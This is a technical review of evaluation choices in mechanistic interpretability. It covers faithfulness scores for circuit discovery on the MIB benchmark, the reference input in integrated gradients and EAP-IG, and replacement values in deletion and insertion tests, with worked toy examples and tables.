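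| Faithfulness | CPR | CMD, reversed | Clipped distance, reversed | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Clipping keeps every circuit's score between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to follow progress as a circuit grows. However, it gives the same score to a circuit that recovers nothing, a circuit with three times the full model's margin, and a circuit that pushes the model further towards the wrong answer than full ablation does.

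The choice between CPR and CMD matters because circuits on MIB can greatly overshoot the full model's margin. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on name completion with Gemma-2 2B. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must average about 3.9 times the full model's margin. Given the weights, most of the remaining 2.95 must come from circuits that keep a fifth or a half of the network. A high CPR therefore mainly measures how strongly a large part of the network favours the right answer once the connections that work against that answer are removed.

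Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining what the intact model does, including any undesirable behaviour. In their results, Uniform Gradient Sampling does well on CMD but much less well on CPR. This method learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the model's output. On GPT-2 its CMD is 0.03, close to the 0.02 of exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly. Its CPR is 0.97, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, because it was never trained to outperform the model.

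### Ranking connections by sign or by size

Mueller and colleagues rank connections by signed attribution for CPR and by absolute attribution for CMD. The mismatched scores of EAP-IG-inputs suggested this, and their appendix confirms it.

To see why, suppose we add 95 components with no effect to the toy network of five, and a method recovers every contribution exactly. With signed ranking, A, B, C and D come first, then the idle components, then the harmful component E. Faithfulness climbs to 1.5 at 4% of the network and stays there until E enters the circuit at the end, giving a CPR of 1.47 and a CMD of 0.49. With absolute ranking, E comes second. Faithfulness dips to 0.1, then reaches 1 at 5% of the network and stays there, giving a CPR of 0.98 and a CMD of 0.03.

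The idle components change which ranking has the better CMD. In the original network of five components, signed ranking is better on both scores, with a CMD of 0.34 against 0.50 for absolute ranking. In the larger network, absolute ranking has the better CMD because the overshoot lasts through the circuit sizes that carry nearly all the weight, while the early dip falls at sizes that carry hardly any.

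Signed ranking is risky if the signs are unreliable. On name completion with Qwen-2.5, EAP, which takes one gradient where EAP-IG takes several, has a CPR of 0.26 under signed ranking, slightly below the 0.28 of random circuits. The same attributions ranked by absolute value have a CMD of 0.15, against 0.72 for random circuits. CPR can differ from 1 by at most about the CMD of the same circuits, so absolute ranking must give EAP a CPR of at least about 0.85. MIB chose signed ranking to suit CPR, but here it cut EAP's CPR by more than two thirds.

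*Slaying the Hydra* compares signed and unsigned rankings for three attribution methods, averaging scores over fifteen combinations of model and task. Signed ranking had the higher mean for all three methods, even though the paper's score, CRS, gives no credit for overshoot. The means were 0.59 signed and 0.50 unsigned for exact patching of one attention head at a time, 0.53 and 0.43 for EAP, and 0.48 and 0.44 for EAP-IG. Signed ranking probably did better because CRS gives far more weight to small circuits, where a harmful component does the most damage. However, the worst result for EAP-IG was much lower with signed ranking (0.07 against 0.24).

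### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues received eight methods from three teams in the MIB competition, and different methods led on CPR and CMD. The best on CPR was a hybrid that averaged the connection scores of three EAP variants and a slower pruning method that started from EAP-IG's scores. The best on CMD filtered out connections with unstable signs. On name completion with GPT-2, the hybrid had the better CPR (2.43 against 1.89), while the filtering method had the better CMD (0.02 against 0.03). Arad and colleagues suggest that filtering may act as a regulariser, removing strong but inconsistent effects and so keeping the circuit closer to the full model.

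These leads are less secure than "best" suggests. The hybrid has results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task. It beats the filtering entry on both scores for one of them, multiple choice with Qwen-2.5 (1.19 against 1.04 on CPR, 0.04 against 0.08 on CMD). The filtering entry covers nine combinations but does badly on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, where its CMD is 0.45 and plain EAP's is 0.09. A third entry, which scores whole paths from input to output instead of single connections, has a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 and 0.35 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task.

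According to the captions of the shared task's tables, all scores come from the private test set, but the rows for older methods repeat MIB's main results, which differ from the private-set results that Mueller and colleagues list separately. On GPT-2 name completion, exact patching has a CPR of 2.30 in the main results and 2.39 on the private set, so an entry that scored 2.37 beats only the main result. Exact patching also has a CMD of 0.01 on the private set, better than any entry's, but the shared task's CMD table leaves it out.

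Besides a plain average over tasks, the leaderboard shows a "Score", which is the average after applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, to each CPR or CMD. Mueller and colleagues do this so that no single task dominates. The sigmoid can also change how methods rank. A method with CPRs of 3.0 and 0.5 on two tasks has a higher plain average than one with 1.6 on both (1.75 against 1.6), but a lower average after the sigmoid (0.79 against 0.83).

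### An early curve and a late one

The weights explain the two curves that *Slaying the Hydra* uses to argue against linear averaging. Both curves come from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "has" or "have" to match the subject. With one ranking of attention heads, even the smallest circuits recover part of the behaviour. With the other, circuits recover nothing until they include about 1% of the heads, and then they overshoot.

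| | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

As expected, the late curve scores better on CPR, because overshoot raises CPR. It also scores better on CMD, even though overshoot worsens CMD, because its complete failure at circuit sizes up to 1% adds only about 0.014. The early curve rises sooner but falls short of 1 by a total area of about 0.06.

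For a curve h measured at sizes ℓ₁ to ℓ_J,

CRS(h) = Σ w_j · min{1, h(ℓ_j)} / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the local spacing of log ℓ_j. For the sizes in the middle, this is half the logarithmic distance between the two neighbours, and for the sizes at the ends it is the whole distance to the only neighbour. On MIB's grid, every size ends up with between 9% and 11% of the weight. The four sizes up to 1% carry 39%, so a curve that is zero at all four can't score more than 0.61.

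CRS changes both the axis and the treatment of overshoot, but the logarithmic axis is what reverses the order of the two curves. The late curve's published CPR of 1.01 and CMD of 0.05 imply an area of about 0.03 above the line at 1 and 0.02 below it. Capping the curve at 1 but keeping the linear axis would therefore give about 0.98, still higher than the early curve's 0.94.

The same choice affects how whole methods compare. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, which learns to rank components by patching sets of them together. The main competing method is Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr). On the paper's own fifteen combinations, MAttr has the highest CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD, but the two methods have similar mean CRS, at 0.59 for JuntaLearner with default settings and 0.58 for MAttr. On twelve combinations from MIB, MAttr scores better on CPR and CRS, while JuntaLearner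 scores much better on CMD, where the reported totals imply averages of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.75 of a method that recovers nothing, even though its circuits recover the behaviour earlier than JuntaLearner's.

The same paper introduced CRS and JuntaLearner and used CRS to choose JuntaLearner's settings, so JuntaLearner's lead on the first set of tasks deserves some caution. On MIB, the rival method scores better on CRS, which is some evidence that the score wasn't designed to favour JuntaLearner, but that comparison used only one training run per combination.

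### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

The weighting can determine which of two models looks easier to understand, as well as which method looks better. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained a standard and a robust copy of GPT-2 Small to predict the next token on the same additional billion tokens of text. Elimadi also trained the robust copy against an attack that shifts the model's internal representation of each token, within a small radius, in whatever direction raises its error. After training, the attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36, while both kept over 99% accuracy on name completion.

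Elimadi tested whether a model with simpler representations also has smaller circuits. The robust model has simpler representations by several measures. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations using a few active features at a time, used 1,196 features on the task's key words in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. To find circuits, Elimadi scored all 32,491 connections with EAP-IG and ranked them by absolute attribution. Elimadi then measured faithfulness on 200 prompts at sixteen circuit sizes, from one connection to all of them. The table gives the smallest of these sizes at which each model reached a target faithfulness.

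| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needs a quarter as many connections as the standard model to reach 90% faithfulness, and an eighth as many to reach 95%. Yet the standard model has the larger area under the faithfulness curve, at 0.87 compared with 0.60.

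The area is taken over the natural logarithm of the number of connections and isn't divided by the length of the axis, so a perfect curve would score about 10.4. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the sixteen published values reproduces both areas. The same method also lets us average the curves in other ways, dividing by the axis length so that a perfect curve scores 1.

| Average of the same two curves | Standard model | Robust model |
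|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, from 1 connection (as published, rescaled) | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| The same, with negative faithfulness set to 0 | 0.415 | 0.405 |
| Logarithmic, from 32 connections (0.1%) | 0.523 | 0.502 |
| Logarithmic, from 256 connections (0.8%) | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Linear | 0.944 | 0.964 |

The robust model wins on a linear axis like MIB's, but the standard model wins on a logarithmic one. The ranking can change because neither model does better at every circuit size. The standard model does better between 64 and 512 connections, a range that covers a fifth of the logarithmic axis but little more than 1% of the linear one. The robust model does better from 1,000 connections upwards. Starting the logarithmic axis at 256 connections instead of 128 also puts the robust model ahead.

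More than half of the standard model's published lead comes from negative values. With 32 connections, its faithfulness is −1.08, so restoring those connections moves the model further from the right answer than leaving everything ablated. Elimadi thinks the likely cause is absolute ranking, which adds harmful connections early. Treating all negative values as zero shrinks the standard model's lead from 44% to about 2%. The published areas therefore mostly reflect how badly very small circuits fail.

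Elimadi doesn't present the area as a measure of circuit size. On this view, neither model's subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough below 85% to count as a circuit, and the area there describes only partial recovery. That is reasonable, but it means choosing a cutoff again, and the robust model's advantage depends on which cutoff is chosen. It has no advantage at 85%, a fourfold advantage at 90% and an eightfold one at 95%. At 98%, the rounded values give only a twofold advantage, with the robust model needing 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000. The fourfold figure depends on a difference of only 0.01, because the standard model's faithfulness is 0.89 at 2,000 connections and 0.90 at 4,000. The robust model's curve also doesn't rise steadily, falling from 0.97 at 2,000 connections to 0.92 at 4,000.

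The evidence that robust models need fewer connections is stronger than the evidence for how many fewer. All four robust models that passed checks on task accuracy and genuine robustness needed fewer connections than the standard model to reach 90% and 95% faithfulness. In a pair trained on a different body of text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, compared with 4,000 and 8,000 for the standard model. But each circuit search was run only once, on one set of prompts, and Elimadi didn't measure how much the standard model's curve would vary with retraining.

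### Which sizes should count

The usual argument for favouring small circuits is minimality. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) appeals to it when comparing two discovery methods, and considers a curve better if its unfaithfulness drops faster as connections are added. *Slaying the Hydra* adds that large circuits are poor for telling methods apart, because nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the time it keeps half the network.

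A small circuit may score badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attributions. For example, the highest-scoring connections may not form a complete path from input to output. When Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a search that keeps them connected, the area for EAP-IG on name completion rose by 0.81, nearly as much as the standard model's entire published area. Very small sizes also penalise methods that work with large units. Mueller and colleagues found that a single component could exceed the smallest size limits and leave the circuit empty, so they ranked individual neurons instead.

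A stronger reason to count large circuits is that some behaviour can't be recovered without them. Elimadi's standard model needed about half of its connections to reach 95%. For a safety reviewer checking whether anything outside a proposed circuit still affects an answer, the last 5% is what matters, but it would hardly change a score dominated by circuits of a few dozen connections. A logarithmic axis can weight circuit sizes as unevenly as a linear one. *Slaying the Hydra* also uses CRS to summarise how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is patched, usually at sizes from 1 to 25 attention heads. Over that range, the CRS formula gives 19% of the weight to the top-ranked head alone.

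MIB's linear area is hard to justify by Mueller and colleagues' aim of capturing faithfulness and minimality together. Circuits of up to 5% of the network get 7% of the weight, so the area captures faithfulness at large sizes and very little minimality. CRS suits the search for circuits small enough to read, provided a working circuit is possible at the smallest size. For claims about nearly complete recovery, the number of connections needed to reach each of several high faithfulness targets is more informative than either area.

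## The reference input in integrated gradients

CPR and CMD score an ordering of connections, and the method with the best average results on MIB gets its ordering from integrated gradients. Changing the reference input can change the attributions even if the model, the input and the output stay the same.

For a model f, an input x and a reference x′, the attribution of feature i is

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

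As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change.

### The total and the split

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in output:

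Σ IG_i(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′).

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the terms (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i add up to the rate at which the output changes with α, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that the property holds for any reference.

Completeness fixes the total but says nothing about how to split it. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The integral works out to

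IG₁ = (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ + x′₂)/2 and IG₂ = (x₂ − x′₂)(x₁ + x′₁)/2.

| Reference | Output at the reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 |

All five references have an output of 0, and the attributions in every row add up to 6. But even the sign of an attribution can change with the reference. From (4, 0), x₁ falls to 2 while x₂ is positive, which lowers the product, so x₁ gets a negative attribution.

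Completeness can therefore be used to check whether the calculation is accurate, but not whether the reference is a good one. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and Sturmfels and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′). With (0, 0) as the reference and the gradient taken at the end of each step, the attributions add up to 7.2 with five steps and 6.03 with 200, while the exact total is 6.

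### Features that equal their reference value

If x_i = x′_i, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the feature gets an attribution of zero however the model uses it. With a black image as the reference, black pixels therefore always get zero attribution, even when they matter to the prediction. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier's correct prediction of "killer whale", the attributions left out the black parts of the whale. A reference image of any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

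Their medical example is more worrying. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With an all-zeros reference, blood sugar gets no credit for the high-risk prediction, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

Stating that the reference was "zero" may not tell readers which values get no credit. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a zero reference and shows it as a grey image, presumably because its networks take rescaled pixel values in which zero is a medium brightness. The colour that gets no credit can therefore differ between two researchers who both accept a default of zero. Similarly, if a hospital rescales blood sugar so that the average patient has a value of 0, a zero reference means average blood sugar.

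### What counts as missing

The need for a reference comes from game theory, which inspired the method. To measure a player's contribution to a coalition, one compares the coalition with and without that player. The same comparison for a pixel needs a value to represent the pixel's absence, because most models can't accept an image with a pixel missing. The table lists the main reference values proposed for images.

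| Reference | What "missing" means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The pixel has one fixed colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| Maximum distance | The pixel has the allowed value furthest from its real one | The reference reveals a lot about the original image |
| Blurred image | Fine detail is gone but coarse shapes remain | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little |
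| Uniform noise | The pixel could be any colour with equal probability | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the image | The pixel's value is known only roughly | The result depends on the width of the noise |
| Maximum entropy | The input carries as little information as possible | It needs a definition of information |
| Training images | The pixel could be whatever it is in other real images | It takes many samples |

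*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposes the maximum-entropy reference because a reference is supposed to be uninformative. But "uninformative" can mean either that an input has no visible structure or that it leaves the classifier completely undecided, and an input can meet one condition without the other. For example, a classifier may assign an image of pure noise to a class with some confidence, and may be completely undecided about an image with plenty of structure.

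The noise and training-image references come from distributions, so one draw is somewhat arbitrary. A method called expected gradients draws many references from a distribution D and averages the attributions:

EG_i(x) = E[IG_i(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from D.

Averaging attributions over several references differs from using the average reference. In the toy example, averaging the attributions from (2, 0) and (0, 3) gives 3 for each feature. Using the average reference, (1, 1.5), gives 2.25 for each feature, because the output at that point is already 1.5.

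Averaging over several references reduces the blindness to particular colours, but Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem, since the researcher must now choose a distribution of references. Averaging also requires more samples for the attributions to add up to the right total. Using training images makes every reference realistic, but the points between the reference and the input are blends of two photographs, still unlike anything in the training data.

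The distribution can also affect how convincing the map looks. With Gaussian noise, expected gradients is very similar to SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to produce cleaner maps. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that these maps are smooth because the noise treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so the network can't rely on one pixel in a correlated group. If so, the smoothness comes from an assumption about missing pixels and isn't evidence that the map is accurate.

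Sturmfels and colleagues give an example of why people shouldn't choose a reference by looking at the maps. They used a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer, and a network with over 99% accuracy on it. A simple edge detector traced the digit, which is what most people would expect a good map to show. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing that patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. After comparing the alternatives, they reached no conclusion about which reference is best.

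### Weighting the references

Expected gradients gives every sampled reference the same weight. In *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some references suit an image better than others, and that bad ones weaken the result. Their method computes attributions from each reference separately, then masks pixels in order of attribution until the model's score falls by half. It treats a reference as better if this takes fewer pixels, and weights it in inverse proportion to that number. For two references that need 100 and 400 pixels, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

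They compared this with equal weighting on six image classifiers, using 5 to 10 references per image and only images that the models classified correctly. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell by 24% to 35%, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. A second score, which measures how well the top pixels overlap with the outline of the object, rose by a reported 10% to 17%. The paper's figure of 15% for VGG19 seems to be wrong, since that model's averages of 0.427 and 0.457 imply a rise of 7%.

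The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method gives more weight to references whose attributions do well when pixels are masked, and the deletion test also masks pixels. The overlap score avoids this circularity, but it is higher for maps that match human expectations, and in the digits example such a map would have been wrong.

The new weights also add new settings. Someone must choose the neutral value that replaces masked pixels. The 50% target is also a cutoff, which Tran and colleagues defend by comparing it to the median lethal dose in toxicology. The weights differ from image to image, so each image is compared with its own mixture of references. It is also unclear how much researchers gain by discarding the worst references, because the paper reports two different deletion areas for ResNet50 after filtering, 0.0287 and 0.014.

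*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) bases the choice of reference on the question the researcher wants to answer. Shapley values divide an output among features by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be introduced. They also need a set of reference cases, and Hentschel complains that people usually pick the full training sample, a random subset or a few cluster centres because these are representative or convenient. Hentschel argues that a researcher who wants to know why the model gave a particular output rather than its overall average prediction should use observed cases with neutral predictions as references.

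Applied to integrated gradients, this proposal determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. If the neutral output in the toy example is 0, all five references in the first table qualify, and the attributions depend on how common each neutral case is. If 90% of the neutral cases are at (2, 0) and 10% at (0, 3), x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 5.4, and swapping the percentages swaps the attributions. This is still better than an arbitrary choice, because the mixture comes from the data and others can check it. But the same model and input would get different attributions with data from another population, and someone has to decide how close to neutral a prediction must be.

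### Weighting along the path

Even with a fixed reference, the integral has a built-in weighting, because it counts equal steps of α equally, while the output usually changes at an uneven rate. Miglani and colleagues measured this on 2,500 ImageNet images, with a zero reference and 200 steps. In the Inception-v3 network, the output had on average made 90% of its total change by α = 0.28. The remaining 72% of the path was saturated, meaning that the output hardly changed.

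They split each attribution into a left part, from before the 90% point, and a right part, from after it. By completeness, the left parts add up to 90% of the total and the right parts to 10%, yet the right parts were larger in absolute size. In the table, a similarity of 1 means two sets of attributions have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network | α at the 90% point | Size of right relative to left | Similarity of left to full | Similarity of right to full |
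|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A stretch of the path that adds little to the output can dominate the attributions because large positive and negative values cancel in the sum. Suppose two pixels have attributions of 6 and 3 from the stretch before the 90% point, and 10 and −9 from the stretch after it. The second stretch adds only 1 to the total of 10, but the final attributions are 16 and −6, so the second pixel appears to count against the prediction.

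Miglani and colleagues also tested which part ranks pixels better, by removing the highest-ranked pixels in one run and the lowest-ranked in another and measuring the area between the resulting curves. On Inception-v3, the left part scored 0.284, the full attributions 0.249 and the right part 0.157, where higher is better. The left part also changed least when they added a little noise to the image. The order was the same on the other two networks. This is good evidence that the saturated stretch worsens the rankings, at least by these tests, although dropping it improves them only modestly.

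However, dropping it brings back a cutoff. With the split at 99% of the change, the right part is only 1.60 times the size of the left on Inception-v3 and is smaller than the left on VGG-19.

The method of Walker and colleagues needs no cutoff, since it weights each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing. If the output rises steadily, this is the same as averaging over equal steps of output instead of equal steps of α. The method loses completeness because the attributions now add up to ∫(df/dα)² dα, which is 48 instead of 6 in the toy example with reference (0, 0). Rescaling would restore the total. Walker and colleagues support the weighting partly with an image where the gradients at α = 0.02 alone give what they judge by eye to be an excellent explanation.

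The choice of output also affects the weighting. Miglani and colleagues explain the logit of the class. If a researcher explains the class probability p instead, the main term in each gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when p is 0.99. This can reduce the contribution of a saturated part of the path where the model is nearly certain, but Miglani and colleagues warn that using the probability doesn't solve the problem in general.

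A third option is to bend the path so that it avoids saturated regions. *IG2* (2024) does this while also building a counterfactual reference for each input, and it illustrates the need with a function that takes the larger of two features. For max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2), the straight path from (0, 0) gives x₁ a credit of 3 and x₂ a credit of 0, because x₁ is larger all the way along. If x₂ rises first and x₁ follows, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 2. On a straight path from the reference (0, 1), x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. Changing either the path or the reference is enough to give x₂ some credit, so when a method changes both, we can't tell from its results alone which change helped.

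### Counterfactual prompts as references

In a language model, researchers use the same integral to score internal connections, because testing each one by patching is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂z_v,

where z_u is u's activation on the original prompt, z′_u is its activation on the paired prompt, and the last factor is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input on the original prompt.

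In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe a case in which a single gradient fails completely. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it gives on the original prompt. On the original prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP scores every connection as zero.

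Their solution is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It keeps the difference in activations but averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v, summed over k = 1 to m.

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the embeddings of the two prompts, the lists of numbers that represent their words. The method blends embeddings because the words themselves can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

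The reference is the paired prompt, which creates the same blind spot as a black image. In one prompt from Mueller and colleagues' MIB, Nick and John have been at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail, so the answer is John. One of its counterfactuals replaces only the second "Nick" with "Bob". The model's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the activations before the replaced word are identical for both prompts and contribute nothing to any score.

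Another counterfactual replaces the names throughout with Max and Fred, and Max offers the nail. In both prompts, the first person named is the one who appears again. If a component records only that fact, its activation doesn't change, so all its outgoing connections score zero, however much the model relies on the component.

A reference can also introduce differences that the researcher doesn't want to study. Hanna and colleagues' test of gender bias compares "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". This comparison captures the stereotype about nurses, but also the fact that "man" is a masculine word. A neutral reference such as "The person said that" would separate the two better.

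The reference can also change between formulas in the same paper without comment. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing knowledge in language models, gives plain EAP as the activation times the gradient, with no subtraction. Taken literally, that formula has a reference activation of zero, while the paper's EAP-IG starts from a corrupted prompt. The EAP formula may only be shorthand, but anyone who implemented both formulas as written would change two settings at once.

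EAP-IG has two variants. The one above, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the prompts at the embeddings, and the network computes the rest. EAP-IG-activations blends a component's own activations on the two prompts. Suppose that when the embeddings are a fraction α of the way from one prompt to the other, a component's activation is α², and the output is the square of that activation. As α rises evenly from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. With enough steps, the activation variant gives the correct total of 1, but the input variant gives 2/3, because it multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in activation and ignores the uneven rate at which the activation moved. The activation variant needs more passes because it repeats the process for every layer. With five steps and 32 layers, it takes 160 passes instead of 5.

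Mueller and colleagues tested both variants in MIB. They trained a synthetic model to perform name completion with a specified circuit, so that the true connections were known, and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked those connections above the others. They also measured CMD on ordinary models, including on ARC, a set of school science questions. The last row averages the nine other combinations of task and model.

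| Test | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ARC Easy with Llama-3.1, CMD (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge with Llama-3.1, CMD | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Average CMD elsewhere | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.060 |

The input variant has the better average CMD over all eleven combinations only because of the two ARC results with Llama-3.1. On the other nine, the activation variant is slightly ahead. Plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, matches or beats both variants on those two ARC tests, so more gradients don't always improve the circuit. The activation variant's lead on the known circuit comes from one synthetic model and one task. The input variant has a clearer advantage on CPR. For example, it scores 2.08 against 1.60 on name completion with Llama-3.1.

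### What the axioms settle

Supporters of integrated gradients often argue that it isn't just one option among many, because it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable axioms. These usually include completeness and the following requirements:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
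- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features interchangeably, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

Miglani and colleagues repeat a strong form of the claim, that integrated gradients is the unique method with completeness, sensitivity and linearity. That can't be right, because changing the features one at a time in a fixed order, and crediting each with the resulting change in the output, also satisfies all three. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), starting from (0, 0) and changing x₁ first, this method credits x₁ with 0 and x₂ with 6, while integrated gradients credits each with 3.

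That method violates symmetry, an axiom that the online textbook chapter *Deep Model Explainability* lists. At (2, 2), the two features are interchangeable, but the fixed order gives them 0 and 4. Averaging over both orders satisfies every axiom on the list, but it can still give different values from integrated gradients. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while averaging gives 1/2 and 1/2.

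Even if we allow only methods that follow a single path, the listed axioms don't require that path to be straight. For example, each feature could complete a share α^c of its total change, where c is the size of that change. Features with the same start and end then move together, which preserves symmetry. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), this path gives attributions of 2.4 and 3.6. To exclude it, we need a further axiom, such as one requiring that measuring a feature in different units doesn't change its attribution.

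The axioms don't help with choosing the reference, because they all take x′ as given. All five rows of the first table satisfy them. They don't help with choosing a mixture of references either. Tran and colleagues prove a version of completeness for their weighted average, but the proof works for any weights that add up to 1, including the equal weights they reject. The axioms alone also don't determine the weighting along the path. Cutting the path at the 90% point breaks exact completeness, but it improved the rankings in Miglani and colleagues' tests, so someone who trusts those tests has a reason to give up exact completeness.

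The best defence of integrated gradients is that the reference is part of the question. An attribution explains why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′). A pixel that is black in both images can't explain why their outputs differ, so its attribution should be zero. According to Sturmfels and colleagues, the paper that introduced the method also accepted this result, since a feature that counts as missing shouldn't get credit. In the toy example, using the reference (2, 0) means asking what happens when x₂ arrives with x₁ already in place, so the whole change is due to x₂. Hentschel's rule that the question should determine the reference follows the same reasoning.

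This reply doesn't justify using a default reference without considering it. A doctor who asks why a patient is at high risk probably doesn't want a comparison with someone whose blood sugar is zero. The reference also doesn't fully specify the question. With (0, 0) as the reference, the straight path gives attributions of 3 and 3, while the curved path gives 2.4 and 3.6, although the output changes from 0 to 6 in both cases. The question should therefore also state the path and its weighting.

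## What replaces a removed pixel or word in insertion and deletion tests

Like integrated gradients, insertion and deletion tests compare an input with a version that represents its absence. The replacement value serves as the reference input, and the choice of value can determine which attribution method scores best.

### The two tests step by step

Both tests process the pixels in equal-sized groups, starting with those with the highest attribution. After replacing each group (deletion) or restoring it (insertion), the researcher runs the network and records its output for the predicted class. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

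Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion score of 0.27 when removed pixels are replaced with black. They interpret this as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the albatross at all. This interpretation is exact only if the predicted probability of "albatross" stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A probability that fell immediately to 0.54 and then declined steadily to 0 as the remaining pixels were removed would give the same score.

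Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for the two tests. The most important pixels often form an oval, and the classifier may mistake an oval on a plain grey background for a balloon, so insertion starts from a blurred image. Blurring works less well for deletion, because if the network can recognise blurred objects, the removed pixels will seem unimportant.

Text raises the same problem. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the sentiment, while replacing it with "never" hardly changes it, so the word could seem crucial or unimportant depending on the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) recommends masks that keep or remove each feature completely, partly because researchers can't half-remove a word the way they can darken a pixel halfway. The experiments below all use images.

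### A linear model with two best orders

The model f = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 13 at the input (10, 1). Removing a feature with weight w_i, value x_i and replacement value r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i). One researcher might replace removed features with zero, while another might use the dataset means, which are 9 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

| | Replacement (0, 0) | Replacement (9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
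| Cost of removing x₁ | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of removing x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Deletion area, x₁ first | 4.75 | 11.5 |
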